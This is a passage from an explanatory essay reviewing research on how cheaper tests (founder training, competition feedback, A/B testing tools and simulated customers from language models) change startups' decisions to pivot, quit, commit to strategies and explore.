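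This error produces false passes, which by Bayes' rule do the most damage when most ideas are bad. Its size depends on what the founder counts as a pass. The share of non-buyers on the point of paying was 4.3% in both the real and the simulated messages, so the simulation overstated interest but not readiness to pay. A founder who counts questions about price will therefore be misled, but one who counts only payments may not be.

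*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes language models as "at best, partial proxies" for people. *TwinStore* (2026), written by the makers of the simulated store that Kim and colleagues used, recommends using the store to narrow down the options that then go to real customers. That seems sensible for choosing among twenty package designs. It is riskier for business ideas, because Hut and Masoero warn that screening can discard whatever appeals to people the model represents badly, and startups often seek unusual customers.

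Wu and Wang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, studied 1,800 Chinese startups between 2011 and 2020. Those that combined AI with prototypes and A/B tests released more products in less time, while firms that had only one of the two gained little. The AI predated ChatGPT and was mostly software for analysing data, and the number of products released doesn't measure how well they sold.

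### Training founders to test

Bayes' rule describes what a founder should believe after a test. She still has to decide what to do next, and a few weeks of teaching can change that decision.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomized trials with 759 firms, run in Milan in 2016 and 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019. The researchers advertised a free management course and randomly assigned the firms that applied to one of two versions. Both versions had the same number of sessions and the same instructors, and taught founders to map out a business on one page, interview customers, run surveys and do A/B tests.

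In one version, founders used these tools however they liked. In the other, the instructors pushed founders to behave like scientists. The founders had to explain why their business should work, use that explanation to make predictions that could turn out wrong, test those predictions and revise their beliefs afterwards. One London founder, who sold consumer electronics, thought that customers know little about technology and just want their problem solved. He predicted that he would sell more by advertising solutions than products, and tested this by advertising some memory cards as the solution for particular devices. These sold much better than the rest, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

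Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 in London. Over that time, 34% of all firms gave up their projects. Scientific training raised the rate by 9.8 percentage points, from roughly 29% to 39%, and founders who had it also quit about 2.7 weeks earlier.

The training made no clear difference to the average number of pivots, which Camuffo and colleagues defined as big changes to what a firm offered or to whom. But it raised the chance of pivoting exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the chance of pivoting more than twice by 3.7 points. It may also have led more founders to pivot twice and fewer not to pivot at all, though those estimates are too imprecise to rely on. The first Milan trial, with only 116 firms, had seemed to show that trained founders simply pivot more. Few founders in it had pivoted more than once, so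 the drop in repeated pivots didn't show up.

Their explanation has two parts. A founder with a theory can rank her ideas in advance and try the best first, so a second or third pivot looks less promising to her than to someone trying things in no particular order. She also becomes more aware of how she might be wrong, so she demands a higher chance of success before committing. The first effect alone would make founders quit less. Since they quit more, the second seems to have been stronger.

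Founders who set a higher bar build fewer bad ideas but also drop more good ones. We can't tell from the trials how many of the abandoned projects would have done well. The closest evidence is revenue, which averaged €6,999 more at firms with the scientific training than at the others, against an overall average of about €15,750. But the trials covered only a year or so, and an idea that needed three years to make money would count as a good one to drop.

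It is also hard to tell which firms earned the extra revenue. Camuffo and colleagues estimate the training's effect on average revenue, but not at different points in the distribution. Their only percentile figure, a €29,568 rise in revenue at the 90th percentile, is for the whole sample. Many firms earned nothing, while the largest earned about €1.49 million. With about 380 firms in each version of the course, that one firm raised its group's average by about €3,900, more than half the estimated effect. The gain appeared in all four trials, ranging from €1,517 in the second Milan trial to €12,228 in London, but only the Turin estimate was statistically significant by the usual standard. The training probably raised revenue, but it is unclear whether it did so for the typical founder or for a few at the top.

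### Finding out that you came near the bottom

The trained founders were better at producing evidence. Founders also respond to evidence from other people, which is a bit surprising given their reputation for ignoring bad news.

A draft of *Learning from Feedback* (Howell 2017) uses data on 4,328 ventures that entered 96 U.S. competitions in which founders present their plans to judges. Entrants in 61 of the competitions learned only whether they had won, while those in the other 35 also privately learned their rank. Howell had the scores from all 96, so she could identify the founders who had done badly but were not told how badly.

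She looked only at ventures that lost. Those near the bottom should fail more often than those that nearly won, whether or not anyone tells them their rank. So she measured the gap in survival between the lower and upper halves of the losers, then used a difference-in-differences design to compare that gap in competitions that revealed ranks with the gap in competitions that didn't. If the gap is wider where founders learned their rank, learning it probably caused some of them to stop.

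An earlier draft of *Learning from Feedback* put the rise in abandonment at about 26%, while the published version (Howell 2021) put it at 13%. These may well be nearly the same effect measured against different baselines. In the earlier draft, a low rank cut survival by about eight percentage points, and about 34% of ventures survived. Eight points is almost a quarter of 34%, but only an eighth of the 66% that did not survive. The data also changed, and Howell used 87 competitions in a later draft. Either way, 13% is the figure to use for abandonment.

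A venture counts as surviving here if, in August 2016, at least one person besides the founder listed it as an employer on LinkedIn. A founder who carried on alone therefore counts as having abandoned the venture. Some of the effect could come from founders who let their colleagues go, or never hired any, and kept working.

The ranks did contain information, since judges' scores predicted later funding and hiring even in competitions where founders never saw them. Founders also seem to have weighed the feedback sensibly. They responded more when it was more precise, and less when the venture was mature enough to have other evidence of its quality. Low marks for the team, the market or the finances led founders to quit, but low marks for the technology did not, perhaps because founders know their own technology better than the judges do. Women were about twice as responsive as the average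 founder. Howell concludes that founders treat a venture as an option, which they keep while it might succeed and abandon when the feedback is bad enough. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most entrepreneurs continue regardless of feedback, though many did continue after a low rank.

### Price, design and the rule for stopping

Neither Camuffo nor Howell varied the price of a test. In Camuffo's trials, both groups of founders had the same tools at the same cost, but differed in how well they designed their tests. In Howell's competitions, some founders saw their rank and others didn't, and the rank cost nothing extra because all the ventures had already been judged. These studies are good evidence that design and information matter once tests are cheap. They can't show how much would have happened if tests had stayed expensive, when many of these founders might never have tried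 anything.

The invented numbers allow a rough comparison. Suppose a founder has a strong idea, with a 10% chance of being good, and builds only if it passes the test. Before paying for the test, she gains $440,000 on average, which is $800,000 from good ideas that pass minus $360,000 lost on bad ones that pass. Cutting the price of the test from $50,000 to $25,000 saves her $25,000. Redesigning it so that 10% of bad ideas pass instead of 20% saves her $180,000 on average. If she ignores the result and builds anyway, she loses an average of $800,000 plus the price of the test. For a strong idea, then, acting on the result is worth the most, followed by a better test, and a cheaper test is worth much less than either.

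Price matters more for the long shots, because a lower entry threshold brings them in. But a single $50,000 test would be worth buying for a long shot only if no more than about 1.5% of bad ideas could pass it. At $5,000 the limit rises to just 3.8%, and the test passes 20% of bad ideas. A $5,000 test is cheap enough to repeat, however. A founder who finds new customers for each test, builds only after three passes in a row, and quits at the first failure would come out about $29,000 ahead on average.

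## Choosing a strategy when tests cannot settle the choice and rivals can watch

Suppose Ines's trial with the cafés goes well, and she believes she can make money from surplus bread. She could buy the bread, run her own vans and take the cafés away from the wholesalers who supply them. Or she could offer those wholesalers a cheap extra product to carry in the vans they already run. Either might work, but she can't do both, because no wholesaler will share its customers with a company that is trying to take them.

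In *Foundations of entrepreneurial strategy*, Gans, Stern and Wu (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that a founder who learns everything she can without committing to anything will often end up with several strategies that look equally good. A commitment is a choice that is hard to reverse and closes off other choices. Until she makes one, she faces strategic uncertainty, meaning she doesn't know which workable strategy is best or how rivals will respond.

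### Why the good strategies won't line up in order

The theory rests on four axioms, which Gans and Stern (2017) set out for managers in *Multiple paths to value*. First, an idea can make money in more than one way. Drew Houston, for instance, could have turned his idea for Dropbox into a product for large companies or an app built with software firms, instead of a service that synced anyone's files across computers. Second, a startup lacks the resources to pursue more than one option at a time. Third, it knows too little at the outset to rank the options. Fourth, learning more about one option means partly committing to it, which changes the prospects of the others.

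The last axiom matters most, because without it a founder could try each strategy in turn and pick the winner. *Strategy Experiments in Nonexperimental Settings* distinguishes experiments that a company can repeat from those it can't. Ines can repeat her A/B test on price next week, because next week's visitors won't know about it. But if she spends six months taking cafés from the wholesalers, they will remember that when she asks them for a partnership.

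In an example with invented numbers, Ines can think of six strategies. Interviews, web pages and a few weeks with her own car can show that four of them are worthless. The other two are each equally likely to be worth $12 million or $2 million, and only a real launch can show which.

| What Ines knows before choosing | Average value |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so she picks from all six at random | $2.3m |
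| Which four are worthless | $7m |
| Exactly what each strategy is worth | $9.5m |

Tests without commitment take her from the top row to the middle one. To go further, she has to launch one strategy and switch if it disappoints. If the launch did no harm to the other strategy, she would average the full $9.5 million. If it halved the other's value, she would average $7.75 million. If it destroyed more than about 70% of the other's value, she would never switch, and she would be back at the $7 million she would average by tossing a coin. Her gain depends on how much of the second strategy's value survives the launch of the first, and the price of a test does not enter the calculation.

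The theory leaves open how much does survive in practice. David Clough, who summarised the paper for the Strategic Management Society, suggested that researchers study what commitment costs arise and how innovators perceive them. He noted that trying things out in software looks quick and cheap "at least on the surface", but that the same approach can be dangerous in medical devices, as with the blood-testing company Theranos.

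### Test two, choose one

Gans and Stern advise founders to rule out bad strategies until they have two good ones that they can't rank without committing to one, and only then to choose. They call this "test two, choose one".

One reason to test a second strategy is that a failed test of the first is ambiguous. Agrawal, Gans and Stern point out in *Enabling Entrepreneurial Choice* that any single test mixes up the quality of the idea with the quality of the strategy. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and that a good idea works under half of the possible strategies, while a bad one works under none. A founder who tries one strategy and fails should still put the chance that her idea is good at one in three. If a second strategy also fails, the chance drops to one in five. A founder who quits after one failure will throw away half of all good ideas, and one who quits after two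 will throw away a quarter. (CellCo had a similar problem with its 2G network, since it couldn't tell a poor product from a missing market.)

When one strategy succeeds, founders also learn about the others. In the same example, if the first strategy works, the chance that the second would also work rises from 25% to 50%. This may be why *Theory-Driven Entrepreneurial Search*, by Chavda, Gans and Stern, finds that founders with a theory of their business should sometimes keep searching after a fairly good result. Such founders should also sometimes return to an earlier strategy after trying a worse one, which they can do only if the earlier one is still open.

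A company can sometimes test several strategies with almost no commitment. The drone maker DJI sent staff to an agricultural fair in Iowa, a real-estate convention and a sports meeting in Germany to see who wanted drones, according to STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. Talking to estate agents would not have put off potential customers at the Iowa fair.

Gans and Stern's main example, online grocery delivery, is harder. In the late 1990s several American startups planned to sell groceries online and deliver them in big cities. Webvan decided to replace the supermarket. It raised an initial $120 million in venture capital and spent much of it on a 330,000-square-foot warehouse with five miles of conveyor belts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*. Its founder expected to sell $300 million of groceries a year from that one building in Oakland,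 and planned a second in Atlanta within months whether or not the first did well. Peapod worked with existing grocers instead. Through an early partnership with Jewel-Osco in Chicago, it learned that its best customers were professional women, who wanted to repeat an order and choose a delivery time. Webvan went bankrupt in 2001. Peapod survived, though Gans and Stern say that neither company was a great success.

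Webvan couldn't have settled the choice by running a small trial of each approach. A giant warehouse is cheap per order only when it is busy, so a few vans and a rented shed wouldn't have shown whether one could pay. The problem was that once Webvan had set out to beat the supermarkets, it couldn't easily switch to cooperating with them. Gans and Stern don't blame it for failing to know in advance which approach would work.

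In *Strategy for Start-ups*, Gans, Scott and Stern (2018) advise a founder whose two strategies look equally good to pick the one that best fits her reason for starting the company. They sort strategies by whether a startup works with established firms or competes against them, and by whether it protects its invention or races to market. RapidSOS, which had a way to send a mobile phone's location to the emergency services, found a plausible plan for each of the four combinations. It could replace the whole emergency system with an "Uber for ambulances", supply technology to makers of 911 equipment such as Motorola, work with the insurance companies that pay for ambulances, or start with people whom the system served badly, such as those with epilepsy. The founders cared most about particular groups of patients, so they started there. Motorola later invested in the company anyway, which is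 slightly awkward for the theory, and Gans, Scott and Stern accept that making a choice "does not foreclose all other paths forward".

Other choices have limited later options more strictly. According to MIT Sloan, the online pharmacy PillPack's early decisions ruled out partnerships with the chains CVS and Walgreens but left it free to work with new entrants such as Amazon, which bought it in 2018 for about $1 billion.

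The evidence for "test two, choose one" is thin. Its inventors picked these cases, and in each we can only guess how the strategy the founders didn't choose would have done. The advice probably does more to stop a founder from settling on her first idea, which Gans, Scott and Stern say is common, than to help her find the best idea.

### What cheaper tests change

Cheaper tests let more founders move from the top row of the table to the middle one. They let founders reach the bottom row only if they also reduce the harm that trying one strategy does to the others. Some tests do this. For example, a web page that Ines can take down after two weeks commits her to much less than a leased van. But even a cheap way of finding out whether wholesalers would sign a contract involves telling them what she is planning.

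If many founders have the same idea, this could change how their results are spread, though that is an inference from a theory about one founder's choice and no evidence here tests it directly. Suppose there are many ideas like Ines's, each pursued by many founders. If the founders pick from the six strategies at random, two-thirds of them end up with nothing, a sixth with $2 million and a sixth with $12 million. If cheap tests rule out the four worthless strategies, half get $2 million and half get $12 million. The best results become three times as common and the total failures disappear, but the standard deviation rises only from $4.4 million to $5 million.

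Founders may not scatter at random, though. They may all crowd onto the first strategy that comes to mind. Finding a second that looks just as good would split them up. Suppose the obvious strategy is one of the two good ones. If every founder chooses it, there is a 50% chance that somebody has a $12 million strategy. If founders split between the two, the chance is 75%. No founder's odds improve, but the group is more likely to produce a big winner.

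So cheaper tests should make founders' strategies more varied where founders used to copy each other, and more alike where they used to scatter over bad strategies. The added variety also depends on founders breaking ties differently from one another. They probably do if they choose by purpose, and *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to a school of strategy research, gives another reason to expect it: people with unusual beliefs notice possibilities that others overlook.

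### Launching early and stopping short

A founder could try to get around the paradox by committing in stages. She releases a modest product, sees whether it sells and then develops a better one. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) explain why she might never develop the better one.

In their model, a startup explores a new technology for a time T before releasing a product. More exploration makes a better product, but it costs more and delays the revenue. The founder chooses T to make this as large as possible:

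p(T)(1 − q)Π(T) / (1 + δ)^T − c(T)

Here p(T) is the chance that the exploration succeeds, Π(T) is the profit from the product, δ is the rate at which the founder discounts future money, c(T) is the cost of exploring, and q is the chance that rivals copy the product and compete the profit away.

A higher q leads the founder to explore for less time. If another year of work would raise a product's value from $40 million to $60 million and cost $15 million, it is worth doing when nobody will copy the result. With a 30% chance of copying, the extra value falls to $14 million on average, which is less than the cost, so she should release the product now.

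Then Gans, Kearney and colleagues let the startup release one product and explore again afterwards. Suppose a second version would be worth $60 million and cost $25 million to develop. A startup with nothing on sale would gain $35 million by making it. If the first version is already worth $40 million, however, the second adds only $20 million because it replaces the first. That is less than the development cost, so the startup stops. If the first version is worth only $20 million, the second adds $40 million and the startup carries on. It also carries on if a rival copies the first version and wipes out the profit from it, because the startup then has no profit to lose.

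Economists call this the replacement effect, and since Kenneth Arrow described it in 1962 they have mostly used it to explain why large, established firms are slow to innovate. Here it applies to a startup, whose sales of its first product reduce its incentive to develop a better one. Once the first version sells, the founder's best choice is to stop, so a founder who wants the bigger product has to commit to it earlier or begin with something small enough that she won't mind replacing it. Shortage of money makes the problem worse, because a startup with little to spend explores less in the first round and then aims lower in the next.

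Tesla and Better Place are the paper's main example. Both set out in the 2000s to build electric cars with lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries' short range and slow charging, and built stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. Investors put in more than $1 billion, but the company sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went for scrap value in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car, kept working on batteries and reached the mass market with the Model 3 by 2018.

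This example doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because Tesla also released its products in stages. Its first car served a tiny market, so there was little to replace. Better Place never had any success that could have stalled it. Moving early also sometimes wins. In the 1970s Genentech beat Biogen to synthetic human insulin by building the DNA from commercially available materials, while Biogen's team tried a more scientifically interesting method that would have taught it more.

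There is better evidence that incentives can keep people from exploring. In a laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, people ran a simulated lemonade stand and could change its location, recipe and price. Of those paid for profit throughout the experiment, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those paid only for profit in the second half.

Cheap testing encourages founders to launch early and improve later. If the replacement effect is strong, this approach could produce more medium-sized successes and fewer very large ones. This too is an inference, and it would apply least to products that a company can improve at almost no cost.

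### Letting somebody else pay for the test

Tests also teach people who didn't pay for them. If another founder spends a year on surplus bread and fails, Ines learns something for free, so she may prefer to wait. Economists study this under the name of strategic experimentation. Bolton and Harris (1999) set out the problem in *Strategic Experimentation*, and Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) worked out a simpler version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. (A "bandit" is a slot machine. The player has to decide how long to keep feeding one that may never pay.)

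A hypothetical baker earns a safe $100,000 a year and could spend her time on surplus bread instead. If surplus bread is a good business, it brings her a breakthrough worth $300,000 about once a year, at random times, but a bad one never does. A single breakthrough therefore proves the business is good, and each month she tries it without one makes her more doubtful. She discounts future money at 10% a year.

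When should she give up? A year of trying costs her $100,000 of safe income. If she thinks the chance that the business is good is p, the year brings in p × $300,000 on average. It also gives her roughly a p chance of learning that she can earn an extra $200,000 a year from then on, which at a 10% discount rate is worth $2 million. She should stop when the gain no longer covers the cost:

p × ($0.3m + $2m) = $0.1m, so p = 4.3%

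If she ignored the value of what she learns, she would stop when her belief fell to 33%. Without a breakthrough, her belief would take about 3.1 years to fall from 50% to 4.3%.

Suppose ten bakers in different cities watch each other's results. A breakthrough by one is worth $2 million to each of them, so if they acted as a group they would stop only when p fell to $0.1m / ($0.3m + $20m), or 0.5%, after a combined 5.3 years of testing. But each baker would rather the others did the testing. In the equilibria where bakers switch between testing and waiting only a limited number of times, they all stop at 4.3%, like a baker on her own, because by then the last one still testing has nobody to learn from. Together they do 3.1 years of testing, the same as one baker would alone, and often do it slowly. They abandon 4.5% of good businesses, compared with 0.5% if they acted as a group.

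Keller, Rady and Cripps show that players who take turns in ever shorter shifts can get close to the right amount of testing, though they do it too slowly. But Bolton and Harris found that when results arrive gradually, a player may test more than she would alone, because her good news will bring the others back to testing and she will then learn from them. This effect is absent in the bakers' case, because one breakthrough settles everything and leaves nothing more to learn.

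Customers can also wait for each other. Frick and Ishii (2024) model consumers who know they can delay buying a new product and learn from others whether it is any good. A founder's early test may then fail because customers are waiting, which looks the same as lack of interest. Jaske (2022), in *Learning and the Timing of New Technology Adoption*, studies two firms in a market where learning speeds up as the first mover sells more, which can make it worthwhile to start with low prices. Schivardi and Schneider, in *Strategic Experimentation and Disruptive Technological Change*, show how a market can end up with the wrong technology while firms are still learning about both options.

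### When rivals want the same customers

The ten bakers were in different cities, so one baker's success did not hurt the others. Startups often compete for the same customers, which makes waiting dangerous.

Suppose all ten bakers are in one city and the first to break through takes the whole market. If two bakers each think there is a 50% chance that the business is good, and one waits a year while the other tries, the one who waits has a 32% chance of losing the market before starting. So they all try at once, whereas bakers who don't compete for the same customers test too little. They still give up when the chance that the business is good falls to 4.3%, because the winner's prize and the cost of trying haven't changed, but together the ten get through the 3.1 years of testing in under four months.

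Most startups are in between, because a rival can copy part of what they do. Suppose the baker has a breakthrough, and there is an even chance that somebody then copies the business and she returns to her safe $100,000. She should then give up at 7.7% instead of 4.3%. Cheap building tools presumably make copying easier, so they could lead founders to run more tests but give up on each one sooner.

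Rivals can learn the most from public tests. Smith School of Business' *Solving the Entrepreneurial Paradox* recounts how Robert Kearns, who invented the intermittent windscreen wiper, let Ford have a working prototype before he had a signed contract. Ford then made its own. Kearns needed Ford's opinion of the wiper, and could get it only by showing Ford how it worked.

Founders can protect themselves from copying in two main ways. One, which Gans and Stern (2017) call control in *Endogenous Appropriability*, is to get patents and other formal rights. The other is to execute faster than anyone who copies them. Ching, Gans and Stern note in *Control versus Execution* that control delays the launch, while execution lets a startup move ahead of its competitors. Cheaper public tests lower the cost of execution but do little to shorten the delay from control, so they probably push founders towards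 execution.

A startup can also test in a niche its rivals ignore. Netflix began by mailing DVDs to film lovers, and Blockbuster at first dismissed the service because it didn't suit mainstream customers well. In Gans, Kearney and colleagues' model, a niche lowers the chance of imitation and so makes longer exploration worthwhile. But that safety can also leave a startup comfortable in its niche and unwilling to replace its product.

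A founder can test twenty versions of an idea on customers simulated by a language model without any rival seeing the tests. But the results will include the model's errors, and the model tends to make uninterested people sound interested.

### Founders who ask the same model

If founders choose different strategies because they have different beliefs, tools that give everyone similar ideas could make their choices more alike. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, and the gain was largest for the least creative writers. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, but the stories written with its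 ideas were more like each other, so the collection was less varied.

Product ideas show a similar pattern. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for new products for college students and got a less varied set than groups of people produced. Prompting the model to work through the task in steps closed most of the gap. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Gideon Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed brainstorming experiments and found that ideas from people using ChatGPT also overlapped more than those from people working without it.

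These results come from models that are now well out of date, and thinking up an idea in a few minutes isn't much like choosing a strategy over months. Sameness also depends partly on how people use the tools, since better prompts led to more varied ideas. Goldberg and Lam found that variety rose on an image marketplace when AI pictures arrived. So it is uncertain how much AI narrows the range of real startups.

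If it does, the loss would mostly be in the best outcomes. If ten founders are each equally likely to choose either of the two good strategies from before, both will almost certainly be tried, and there is a 75% chance that at least one founder has a strategy worth $12 million. If a language model's advice makes each founder 90% likely to choose the same strategy, there is only a 65% chance that anybody tries the other, and the chance of a $12 million strategy falls to 66%. Each founder's average is still $7 million, so none of them has a reason to ignore the advice.

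Founders who rely on the same test are likely to make the same mistakes. When ten founders each ask their own customers, they make different mistakes, so a good strategy that one of them wrongly drops may survive with another. If all ten ask the same simulated customers, they are likely to drop it together.

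## What A/B testing did to startups

A/B testing software changed the cost of running a test, unlike the trials that trained founders or told them their rank. Thousands of startups adopted it at different times, so researchers can compare each startup before and after adoption.

### Watching 35,918 websites

Koning and colleagues combined three commercial databases. Crunchbase, a directory of technology companies, supplied a list of startups founded between 2008 and 2013. BuiltWith, which records the software running on websites, showed when each startup installed or removed an A/B testing tool. SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic from a panel of web browsers, supplied weekly page views. The combined data cover 35,918 startups over 173 weeks, from April 2015 to July 2018.

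Most of these companies were small. Their average age was four years at the start of the data, 37% had raised money from investors, and the median site had about 1,550 page views a week. Optimizely accounted for 55% of the weeks in which startups had a testing tool, and Google's tools for 22%. The data show that a tool was on the site, but not whether the startup ran any tests or which ones.

Startups with an A/B testing tool had far more traffic than those without one. Koning and colleagues then controlled for several causes of this gap unrelated to testing, one at a time.

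| What the comparison removes | Gain in page views, as reported | The same gain, converted from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time that affect every startup | 280% | about 1,550% |
| Also fixed differences between startups | 46% | 59% |
| Also the number of other tools on the site | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Also each startup's own growth trend | 8.5% | 8.9% |

The two columns differ because the study measured page views in logarithms and treated the differences as percentages, which works only for small differences. A difference of 2.8 on a log scale means about sixteen times the traffic.

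The second row compares each startup with itself before and after it had a tool, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as location or the founders' education. The third row accounts for startups that were adding all kinds of software, and the fourth for those that were already growing quickly. Nearly all of the raw gap comes from which startups chose to test. Startups with a tool had sixteen times the traffic of those without one, but the tool itself probably raised traffic by closer to 10%.

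### Checking the method with fonts

Nobody randomly assigned the A/B testing tools to startups. In the Fuqua School of Business interview *Can 1% Improvements Transform Your Business?*, Sharique Hasan, one of the study's three authors, admits that it is a little ironic to study experimentation without running an experiment.

Koning and colleagues checked their method for false gains by repeating it for cloud font libraries, which let a website load typefaces from another company's servers. A new typeface should barely affect traffic. But when they compared each startup only with itself, adding a font library seemed to multiply page views by 2.4, more than testing tools seemed to in the same comparison. One likely reason is that a site that shuts down loses its fonts, testing tool and visitors together, and by the last week 28% of the sites had no page views. Once they allowed for the number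 of other tools, the font effect was zero.

This is a good reason to prefer the 12% estimate to the 59% one. However, when they also allowed for each startup's growth trend, font libraries seemed to cut traffic by about 4.5%, and chance is an unlikely explanation for that. So the method can be wrong by several points, which is about half of the gain it finds for testing. (In this case it erred downwards, so the true gain from testing could also be larger.)

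The timing also suggests that rising traffic was not what led startups to install the tools. Among 4,645 startups that adopted one, page views showed no upward trend in the year before adoption, and a gain of roughly 8% appeared about a year after it. But a startup that hires its first head of marketing may well install Optimizely the same month, and the new manager's other work would also raise traffic. The timing can't rule this out, because the hire and the installation would happen together. The evidence on fonts can't either, because a font change is unlikely to coincide with such a hire.

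More page views also don't necessarily mean more profit. The closest measure in the data is investor funding, which rose by about 5.5% after adoption, an estimate that is only just statistically significant. Visitors spent about 4% longer on the site but were as likely as before to leave after one page. Some of the extra visitors may also have come from rivals that didn't test, in which case the comparison counts each of them twice, as a gain for one startup and a loss for the other. Koning and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would last if everybody tested.

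Every startup in the sample already had a website with visitors, and even the youngest was about two years old, so Ines's first trial would not appear in the data. The study is mostly about improving existing products rather than finding out whether an idea is any good.

### More empty sites and more busy ones

After adopting a testing tool, a startup was 0.7 percentage points more likely to have no page views in a given week and 1.4 points more likely to have over 100,000, a level that only about 5% of the startups reached. Outcomes appear to have become more spread out.

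The increase in busy sites is weak evidence that outcomes spread out. Startups with testing tools already had much more traffic than the others, so a good number of them were just short of 100,000 page views. If page views follow a bell curve on a log scale, a uniform 12% gain would carry between 1% and 2% of these startups over that line. The study found about that many, so the extra busy sites may reflect only the average gain. The increase in empty sites is better evidence, because a uniform gain would not produce it.

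A week without page views doesn't always mean a startup has failed, though. Koning and colleagues included only startups that had visitors in March 2015, but 4% of them registered no page views in the first week of April. SimilarWeb's panel probably misses some visits to small sites, and a startup that moves to a new web address would also seem to have shut down.

The effects differ greatly by age. The figures below are based on the study's estimates for founders who had not worked at a startup before, among the 14,238 startups with data on founders' careers.

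| Age of startup | Change in page views | Change in chance of an empty week | Change in chance of a week over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −7% | +5.0 points | +0.6 points |
| 4 years | +2% | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| 7 years | +17% | −0.5 points | +2.1 points |

The loss for two-year-old startups could be chance, but the gains for those over about five years old probably aren't. Each earlier startup a founder had worked at added about 10% to the gain in page views, but made no clear difference to the chance of a week with no page views or a week with very many.

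Koning and colleagues interpret the table as showing that young startups fail faster and mature ones grow faster. A young company uses tests to decide whether to continue, while an older one uses them to improve a product that already sells. Hasan says a founder with evidence that something "hasn't worked 75 times" will stop, whereas one with investors' money and no evidence can carry on for years.

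But three years of data can't show whether testing makes startups close more often or only sooner. The data would look the same whether testing led founders to close hopeless startups a year earlier, which saves them a year, or to close companies that would have recovered, which does harm. Young startups are the most likely to close by mistake, because they have the fewest visitors and so the noisiest tests.

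Startups that tested also launched more products. Koning and colleagues counted the weeks in which a news headline about a startup contained "Launches" or "Introduces", using only the 13,186 startups that had raised money. Testing raised the count by 18%, which amounts to one extra launch for every fifteen startups. The increase was 9% when they capped the count at ten to limit the influence of a few very active companies, one of which had launches in 133 of the 173 weeks. The gain again came from older startups, while those under about four years old launched less after they began testing. The overall increase is consistent with the idea that people make more suggestions when these are cheap to try, but it could also arise if journalists write more about growing companies.

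### From 10% to 100%

The journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), reports an improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of A/B testing, compared with about 10% in the 2019 draft.

The draft also measured the gain a year after adoption and got about 8%, so the phrase "after a year" doesn't seem to explain the larger figure. The journal version's explanation is that startups use testing as part of a broader strategy of experimentation, not just to test small changes one at a time. Hasan adds in the interview that small gains compound. A 1% improvement every day for a year would multiply the starting figure by about 38, and a gain of 30% to 100% needs about 26 to 70 such improvements.

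This explains how a large gain could happen, but not why the estimate changed. The choice of controls may be part of the reason. In the draft, the estimate was 59% before controlling for other tools, which is inside the published range, and 12% after. It isn't obvious which estimate is right. A startup might add payment and analytics software because of its test results, in which case controlling for those tools removes part of the benefit of testing. Or a startup that is growing for some other reason might buy testing and other tools at the same time, in which case the higher estimate includes growth that testing didn't cause. The font check suggests that the second problem is large.

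For a typical startup that installs a tool, 10% is the safer estimate. The higher figures may be right for companies that reorganise around testing, which involves much more than installing software. Hasan describes a large technology company that used to settle arguments by the "highest paid person's opinion" and needed a year and a half to move its product decisions to A/B tests. According to a piece for the Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that promotes trials of innovation policy, testing helped only when firms built it into their strategic choices.

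### Why only one startup in six

Only 16.75% of the startups ever used a testing tool during the study, and the share using one in a given week fell from 8% at the start to 6% at the end. Optimizely ended its free plan in December 2017, and hundreds of startups dropped it. So price mattered to some. But Google's free tool was available by then, and five startups in six had never used any. (The free option has since gone. Google closed Optimize on 30 September 2023.)

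The low share of startups that run A/B tests is much easier to understand if testing adds 10% to traffic on average, and nothing for young companies, than if it doubles traffic.

Many startups have too few visitors to detect small improvements with an A/B test. Suppose 5% of visitors sign up, and a new page would raise this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a startup needs about 31,000 visitors for each version. The median site in the study would take 40 weeks to get enough visitors for both, even if every page view came from a different person. A site with 100,000 page views a week would take less than five days. To detect one of Hasan's 1% improvements, the median site would need about 74 years.

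Small startups can still test for big differences. If the new page doubled the sign-up rate to 10%, fewer than 900 visitors would be enough to detect it, and the median site gets that many in four days. But most changes have much smaller effects. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reports that the effects of tested changes usually centre on zero and vary widely around it, as they did in three sets of tests at Netflix. A founder who tries one test will probably learn that her idea made little difference, and she may reasonably conclude that testing isn't worth the effort.

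A lack of skills is another obstacle. According to a Duke University release, *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), 25% of startups with angel or venture funding used A/B tests, compared with 13% of small startups without it. In Silicon Valley about a quarter tested, compared with 19% elsewhere. Hasan's explanation is that programmers and designers don't usually know the statistics, and a small company in Georgia or Chicago has trouble finding someone who does. *The Viability of Continuous Experimentation in Early-Stage Software Startups* (2022), a set of case studies, found only one interviewee who had heard of continuous experimentation, and that person couldn't describe it in detail. Two of the companies were still looking for a product that people wanted, and they tried early versions on customers but were less interested in systematic tests,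 which need work up front.

In the Duke release, Hasan also says that small startups without funding could benefit most. The 2019 draft offers mild support, since the gain was 12% for the whole sample and 9% for funded startups alone. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that the youngest startups gained nothing, unless the startups that benefit are those that have survived for years without investors.

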